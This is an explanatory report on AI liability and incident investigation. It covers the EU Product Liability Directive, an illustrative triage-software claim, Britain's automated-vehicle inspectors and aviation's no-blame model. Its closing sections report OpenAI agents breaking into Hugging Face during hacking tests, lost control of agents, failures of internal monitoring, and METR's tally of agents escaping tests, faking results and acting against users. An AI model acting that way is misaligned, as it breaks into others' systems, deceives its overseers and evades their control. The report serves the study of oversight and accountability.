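The Commission can also limit several of the Act's duties for medical devices, including logging and oversight, where existing device law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

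### Compensation without proof of fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product, while American courts still disagree on this point. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, and it is unclear how many will meet the deadline. Victims in a country that misses it generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

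A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Three sets of rules make this easier to prove:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
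- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Presumed causation.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

In very technical cases, the court must also presume a defect or its effect if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

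The presumption for undisclosed evidence could apply to a company that was merely disorganised because, unlike the American federal rule on lost electronic records, it does not depend on intent.

### Updates and modified systems

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the maker's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that knowledge now includes what was learned while the maker controlled the product. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

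Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service becomes liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a triage model on its own patients could become liable this way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the test in official EU guidance, which is whether a software change altered the product's function or performance in a way the original risk assessment had not anticipated, and whether it changed the hazard or increased the risk. The test suits separate updates better than a system that adapts continuously, because each small change may be too minor to meet it.

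### The law that was withdrawn

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A job applicant rejected by a biased system has usually suffered none of these. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with claims based on fault. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), claimants would have had access to documents about high-risk systems, and courts would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if a company refused to disclose those documents.

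*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and Council. As a result, people harmed by hiring and credit systems depend mainly on national law for compensation, even though the AI Act will require logs and oversight for those systems. The withdrawal also leaves a gap in medicine, because the new presumptions apply only to claims over defective products and don't help a patient who sues a hospital for using AI carelessly.

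### A patient whom the software sends to wait

Suppose a triage system goes on sale in late 2028, after all the duties have taken effect. In 2029, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with nausea and jaw pain. The software rates her case as non-urgent, a nurse approves the rating, and she waits 100 minutes. She is having a heart attack, and the delay does permanent damage worth €200,000 in compensation. Her claim against the maker might go like this:

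1. The hospital reports the incident to the maker and the authorities. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises the Act, authorities can demand the maker's logs but must keep the information confidential. The patient gets nothing from this step.
2. She asks the hospital for an explanation and learns that the software rated her 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 is least urgent, and that the nurse agreed. Together with her medical records, this makes her claim plausible.
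3. The court orders the maker to disclose its logs and test results. It can require them in an easily understandable form, which would have helped the plaintiffs in Benavides.
4. The log shows the software version, the symptoms entered, the rating, and the nurse's approval six seconds later. The test results show that a recent update raised the share of women's heart attacks that the software underrated from 5 to 12 per cent.
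5. The court finds the updated software defective. It presumes causation, because heart damage is typical of delayed treatment. The maker could rebut this by proving, for example, that no doctor would have been free any sooner.
6. The maker blames the nurse. Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, so it has to pay the full €200,000.

The log can prove what happened, but proving that the software is defective requires the test results. Every triage system sometimes underrates the urgency of a patient's condition, so one wrong rating would show little without evidence of how often the software makes that mistake and whether it should have done better.

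The nurse's approval can still save the maker money later, because national law may let the maker recover part of the payment from the hospital. If a court put 30 per cent of the fault on the hospital, the maker would end up paying €140,000. In the C + sH model, s is 1 when the patient sues and falls to 0.7 after the hospital reimburses the maker. Human sign-off is then worth less to the maker than in a system where the victim can collect only the maker's share from it. The patient also no longer bears the risk that the hospital cannot pay.

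The maker could also point to the nurse's review to argue that the software was not defective, since software that a professional checks can be reasonably safe even if it sometimes errs. But courts must consider foreseeable use, and the AI Act warns of automation bias, so the maker would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a busy nurse accepting the rating. A disclaimer would not protect the maker either, because under the directive no contract can limit its liability to the patient.

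The patient could instead sue the hospital for negligence under national law. In that claim, an approval after six seconds would be good evidence that the nurse did not check, or that the hospital had left too little time for checking. The nurse could then become a liability sink, even though the approval did not affect what the maker owed.

### What happens if the logs are missing

The outcome depends on why they are missing.

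| Why the patient has no log | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker has it but does not disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The system could not log, although the law required it | The court presumes a defect |
| The maker deleted it after the legal minimum period | Probably no automatic presumption |
| Only the hospital has it, and she sued only the maker | The directive's disclosure rule does not reach it |

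The second row follows from the presumption about mandatory safety rules. The directive's preamble gives a lack of logging as an example, but until the AI Act's logging duty takes effect, a claimant will need to rely on another law that requires logs.

The third row could matter most often. The AI Act lets companies delete logs after six months if that period suits the system's purpose. A patient has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. If she sues after two years, the maker may already have lawfully deleted the log. The log would then be hard to describe as evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so she may have to rely on the fallback and show that a defect was likely.

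The draft CEN standard would narrow this gap. Where a possible harm is irreversible, it would require companies to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Heart damage would clearly qualify. However, the standard is unfinished, and companies can choose other ways to comply with the Act.

Even a complete log may leave questions open. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Act does not define a way to verify which version of a model was running. This would matter here because the case depends on an update.

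### Whether the presumptions reward good records

Chambers' *Defective by design*, an article for legal practitioners, takes the optimistic view that the presumption for undisclosed evidence gives manufacturers "a powerful incentive to cooperate". The figures from the earlier example of ten crashes show how strong it could be. Suppose that in ten claims over a triage system, full logs would prove the maker at fault in four, while patients without logs could prove only two. Let r be the share of claims with missing logs in which the court presumes a defect and the maker cannot rebut it. The maker then loses

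10 × (r + 0.2(1 − r))

claims without logs. This equals four when r is 0.25. If courts applied the presumption successfully in more than a quarter of such claims, the maker would do better to keep its logs, even if its engineers learned nothing from them.

This is a much better incentive than the penalties in Benavides, but it works mainly against a company that has evidence and withholds it. If most patients sue after the logs have been lawfully deleted, r could easily stay below a quarter. Patients also have to find out that the evidence exists, which the plaintiffs in Benavides nearly failed to do.

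### Logs that defend the company

The pessimistic view is that companies will keep plenty of records but choose ones that protect the company. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs, which usually cover inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors, are not enough because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly concludes that a log can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still not be enough to show that effective oversight was possible.

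Neither the maker nor the hospital has a strong reason to fill this gap. A record of how long each nurse looked at the screen would show the hospital that its staff were overworked, and a patient's lawyer could use it to show the same thing. The maker could use it to recover money from the hospital, but it could also show that the oversight the maker designed did not work. A record showing only that the nurse gave approval is safer for the maker and the hospital, but not for the nurse.

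An approval can be nearly meaningless if the nurse has no time to assess the patient. A nurse who must approve 200 ratings in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If an independent assessment takes four minutes, the nurse can do at most 120, but the log will record 200 approvals. Article 26 should rule out such a workload, because it requires the hospital to give overseers the necessary support. But Bauer's point about procedure suggests that an inspector will find a training certificate easier to check than a nurse's workload.

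There is little evidence yet of how companies behave, since the main duties have not taken effect. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act says that many wrongly assume compliance is the vendor's job. This is one adviser's experience, and it suggests confusion more than a deliberate effort to keep records that shift blame. Some hospitals may have poor records because they expect the maker to keep them.

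*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that there is no evidence human oversight works. The radiology evidence on false alarms suggests that this claim is too strong. But human checks catch missed diagnoses less well, and a heart attack rated as less serious than it is counts as a missed diagnosis.

The optimists are probably right about companies that hide or withhold records, and the pessimists about what companies choose to record. The presumptions can do little to change what companies record, because a court can only order disclosure of records that exist. A logging standard could do more by requiring makers to record how often overseers change a rating and how long they take. Hospitals could then compare those figures with patients' later diagnoses to estimate how many errors the overseers catch. CEN put its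 draft standard out for comment in May 2026 and is due to publish it on 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply.

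## Britain's separation of safety investigation from blame

Britain plans to keep safety investigation separate from blame when self-driving cars crash. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, inspectors will investigate crashes only to prevent future ones, while insurers, courts and a regulator deal with compensation and fault. European product liability law, by contrast, will let an injured person demand records that a company keeps partly to prevent accidents.

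### Who answers for what

The Act applies to cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. A car that needs supervision, such as George McGee's Tesla on Autopilot, cannot qualify. The government's safety principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the comparison Koopman wanted for the Waymo crash in Santa Monica.

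| | Before a crash | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the system | Keeps the car safe and within traffic law | May face orders, fines or loss of the authorisation |
| Person in the driving seat | Takes over when the car demands it | Commits no offence through the car's own driving, with exceptions |
| Insurer | Covers the car | Pays the victim, then may claim from whoever was at fault |
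| Inspector | | Looks for the cause without deciding fault |

Each authorised car must have a company that takes general responsibility for it, and a public register names that company. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate road users or pay a fine. Prosecutors can also charge the company if it misleads the regulator about safety. A robotaxi also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

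The insurance rule comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the carmaker or anyone else at fault.

### When the person in the driving seat is still liable

Section 47 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, that person has committed no offence.

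The protection can continue after the driver takes over. Under some countries' laws, a driver who grabs the wheel to help could be worse off than one who does nothing. In Britain, the driver commits no offence if the car caused the problem and the driver then acted as a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. A clumsy swerve might still count against the driver, but a court would have to allow for the situation the car had created.

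Section 48 removes the protection in four situations:

- The car has issued a transition demand and the time to respond has run out. The protection returns if the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of a response.
- The person leaves the car parked or stopped illegally.
- Nobody has paid a required toll or charge.
- The person has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

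The person also remains the driver for other legal purposes, so being drunk in the driving seat is still an offence. Setting off in an automated car that is obviously in a dangerous state is a new offence.

A driver who claims the immunity has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the time to respond had not run out. That will usually require the car's own log. The recorder that UN rules require for Level 3 cars records both. An innocent driver could lose the immunity because of a gap in the log, so drivers have an interest in good records, as carmakers do when they are wrongly blamed.

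### What inspectors can demand

Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, and establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". They may investigate incidents that could have caused damage as well as those that did. This is an advantage over litigation, because a near miss may reveal the same fault as a fatal crash but leaves no victim to bring a claim.

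Their powers are strong:

- They can require anyone to hand over information, in whatever manner they consider appropriate, and order people not to touch or alter evidence.
- With a warrant, they can enter premises, search them, operate computers and copy or seize what they find. In an urgent case they can do so without one.
- They can require the police to share evidence, and can interview a witness, even a suspect, before the police do. Regulations may limit this.
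- Anyone who obstructs them, refuses a demand without a reasonable excuse or knowingly misleads them can go to prison for up to two years.

An inspector could use these powers to make a company preserve a crash record like the one in Benavides and supply it in a readable form. They would not apply to the Tesla in that case, because the scheme does not cover supervised cars. Inspectors also cannot recover data that a car never stored, so their investigations will depend on what the government requires authorised cars to record.

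The transport secretary appoints the inspectors, who are civil servants, and receives their findings. The transport secretary also authorises the cars and punishes the companies, which could be awkward when an inspector thinks the government authorised a car too readily. By contrast, the NTSB did not answer to Arizona's transport department, which it criticised after the Tempe crash. The Act does give inspectors some independence, because only a more senior inspector can direct their work.

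The transport secretary must also arrange a second kind of inquiry, which investigates the causes of an incident to decide whether to punish the company. Britain therefore keeps blame out of one investigation, but blame remains part of the response to a crash. A carmaker could be questioned about the same software fault both by safety investigators, who are not concerned with penalties, and by people deciding whether to impose them.

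### What inspectors must keep secret

Section 73 makes it an offence for an inspector to disclose information obtained in the job, or use it for another purpose, unless a law authorises it. The same applies to anyone who gets the information from an inspector, except through publication. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

The offence does not cover the company's own copy of a record it gives to an inspector. If a carmaker hands over a log showing that its software failed to respond to a pedestrian, the inspector cannot pass it to the victim's lawyer, but the lawyer can still ask a court to order the carmaker to disclose it. The company therefore mainly gains some assurance that talking openly to an inspector will not give the other side new evidence, such as an engineer's opinion of what went wrong.

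Even that assurance is incomplete, because the UK Parliament left three questions to regulations: who else may receive the information, whether courts may use it, and whether other legal powers to obtain it should cease to apply. The protection could therefore be very strong or fairly weak, which matters to an engineer who must answer an inspector or risk prison.

A further difficulty is that inspectors may include findings in their reports from which readers could infer blame, though they may not express an opinion on it. Allowing such findings is sensible, since a useful report on a software fault has to describe the fault. But if inspectors report that an update stopped a car from recognising stop signs, readers will know who issued the update.

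### What has taken effect

The Act became law in May 2024, but the inspectors' role did not begin then. A September 2024 copy of UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Section 61* (2024) marks the section as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles.

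The Department for Transport next issued a call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. It described the inspectors' work as still to come and compared them to Britain's existing investigators of air, rail and marine accidents. The department asked for views on how to authorise cars, license operators, arrange insurance, apply sanctions and investigate incidents. It was gathering information for later regulations and guidance, not consulting on specific proposals, so the call for evidence did not settle how far to protect what people tell inspectors.

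### The model from aviation

The idea comes from aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also allows a country to release sensitive material, such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, only if its authorities decide that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

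In the United States, federal law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The NTSB applies this bar to the report that contains its analysis and probable cause, but its factual reports can go before a jury, and its investigators can testify about facts they observed. A family's lawyer can therefore use the measurements but has to hire an expert to interpret them. The bar covers only claims for damages, so it would not by itself have kept the NTSB's conclusions about Rafaela Vasquez out of a criminal trial.

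There is fairly good evidence that protecting people who report their mistakes can produce more reports. Danish air traffic controllers once risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001, Denmark introduced a system that kept reports confidential and protected the people who made them. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Denmark also made reporting compulsory, so protection does not explain the whole increase. But a legal duty alone would probably have produced fewer reports, because a controller's mistake often leaves no trace unless the controller mentions it.

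The United States has run a similar scheme since 1976. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

It is much harder to show that such schemes reduce accidents. Airline travel has become far safer since the 1970s, but engines, training and collision warnings improved over the same period. A rise in reports may mean that people are hiding less or that more is going wrong. Denmark's 65-fold rise in one year can only mean that people were hiding less, but it does not show how many accidents the reports prevented.

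Automated cars may also benefit less than aviation did from separating safety investigation from blame. Investigators of an aviation near miss need the pilot's cooperation because they rely partly on the pilot's memory. An automated car can record a near miss whether or not anyone wants to report it. Protecting people from blame should matter most for information the car cannot record, such as an engineer's worry about an update or a manager's decision to ignore that worry.

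### Whether secrecy fails victims and shields companies

Victims and their families often want an explanation as much as money, and a confidential inquiry can withhold part of that explanation. In 2015, a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in southern England and killed 11 men. The High Court let the police have cockpit film held by the accident investigators, but not what the pilot had told the investigators. In 2022, the court refused to release the film to the coroner holding the inquest into the deaths. Its concern for future investigations was reasonable, but bereaved families had to accept that investigators held evidence the inquest could not see.

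Secrecy could also protect a careless company. Britain's insurance rule prevents much of the resulting harm to victims, but not all of the harm to safety. In the earlier hypothetical example, ten crashes each caused $10 million of harm. Full records would have proved the maker at fault in four of them, but without those records, fault could be proved in only two. Under the British rule, insurers pay the victims of all ten crashes in either case.

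| | Victims receive | Insurers recover from the maker | Insurers are left paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers can use the records | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Only inspectors can use them | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |

Secrecy here costs insurers $20 million, which they will probably pass on to motorists through higher premiums, but it costs the victims nothing. It also reduces the maker's share of the harm, s, from 0.4 to 0.2, which weakens the maker's financial incentive to prevent future crashes. Inspectors would have to make up for that by finding faults that the threat of liability would not have led the maker to fix. The second row is an extreme case because section 73 does not stop insurers from seeking the maker's own copy.

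Some critics worry that the facts reach the courts despite this separation, and that witnesses will learn to say little. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a claim over the death of a passenger in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal held that an English judge could consider the official accident report, including its expert opinions. That goes further than American law allows. Regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 could set a different rule for those vehicles. If they don't, carmakers can expect inspectors' reports to be used in court.

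A good compromise would be to admit recorded facts, such as speeds and software versions, as evidence but exclude what people told inspectors in confidence. Victims cannot easily recreate the data, but they can hire experts to interpret it. Engineers might not answer inspectors candidly without this protection, so victims lose less when those answers are excluded. This would be close to the American rule but would protect witnesses more.

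### An inquiry by invitation: OpenAI and Hugging Face

AI companies have no comparable system. An incident in July 2026 showed how an inquiry works without one. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

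OpenAI investigated the incident itself and invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August and the outsiders published their 91-page report the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

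The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They are unusually open about the terms they worked under. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI offered the last two visits so that they could fill gaps in their first drafts. They received more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents did. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

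| | British inspector, once the law is in force | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can demand, search and seize | By invitation |
| Scope | Any cause of the incident | Period and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Control of the report | Inspector, subject to regulations | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Protection for evidence | Disclosure is an offence unless authorised | No equivalent law |

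The limits on scope matter most. The outsiders studied what the agents did, but their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation, its planned fixes, and related incidents before and after the attack. By contrast, after the Tempe crash the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and safety culture as well as its software. An inquiry limited to the software or the agents cannot determine whether the company should have prevented the harm.

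OpenAI's control over the text seems to have mattered less. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit they knew that their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour makes the report more credible. But an investigator who needs an invitation to the next incident has a reason to be gentle about this one. A British inspector does not need an invitation, so would be free of that pressure even if the law kept nothing secret.

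### Whether California used OpenAI's safety findings against it

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

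California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on safety findings that the company published. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure about failures in monitoring agents inside the company and a research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. The complaint also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Lawyers can also cite a company's hazard log against it.

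It is less clear whether the state relied on the METR investigation. According to Xinhua, the complaint puts the number of attacking agents at about 700, which is also METR's figure, but the complaint's introduction does not mention METR.

Other evidence came from the state's own inquiry, in which OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference helps the state argue that OpenAI misled the public, so the company's failure to disclose the other incidents may hurt it more than its disclosures do.

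A British-style law would not have kept OpenAI's publications out of court, because section 73 protects what inspectors collect, not what a company publishes. Under such a law, a company that gave the figure of 80 to a no-blame inspector would have had some protection against its use in a lawsuit, but the public might not have learned the figure.

The financial threat is hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

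Staying quiet would not have kept the incidents out of court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against five AI companies, opens with incidents from news reports, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to Philadelphia's police.

### What each side says about disclosure

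OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had published technical and independent reports. He added that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, so the suit appears to single OpenAI out. Two months before the suit, OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, along with six reports of such behaviour.

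The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about the incidents it chooses and still resist questions about the rest.

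Outside commentators mostly want more disclosure. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the state, it is hard to believe that its public statements about transparency are sincere. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed that OpenAI's own report said so little about its decisions and safety culture, and found the outsiders' report far more revealing. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI has not published risk assessments it had promised, which would be evidence from before the harm.

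None of these sources shows that the lawsuit, which is only a few weeks old, has made AI companies disclose less. Cautious lawyers might advise companies to publish fewer findings, since the state quoted OpenAI's, or to publish every incident, since the state also used the gap between 80 and 27.

METR proposes that companies track such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, goes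 further and asks for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. If companies won't agree to this, the commenter wants them to be legally required to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

The commenter's proposal would fix the main weakness of the OpenAI inquiry, which was that the company under investigation helped decide what the investigators could examine. Access on that scale would produce many more findings of the kind California quoted. A legislature that created such a body would have to decide which of those findings a state could use in court, a question Britain has so far left to regulations.
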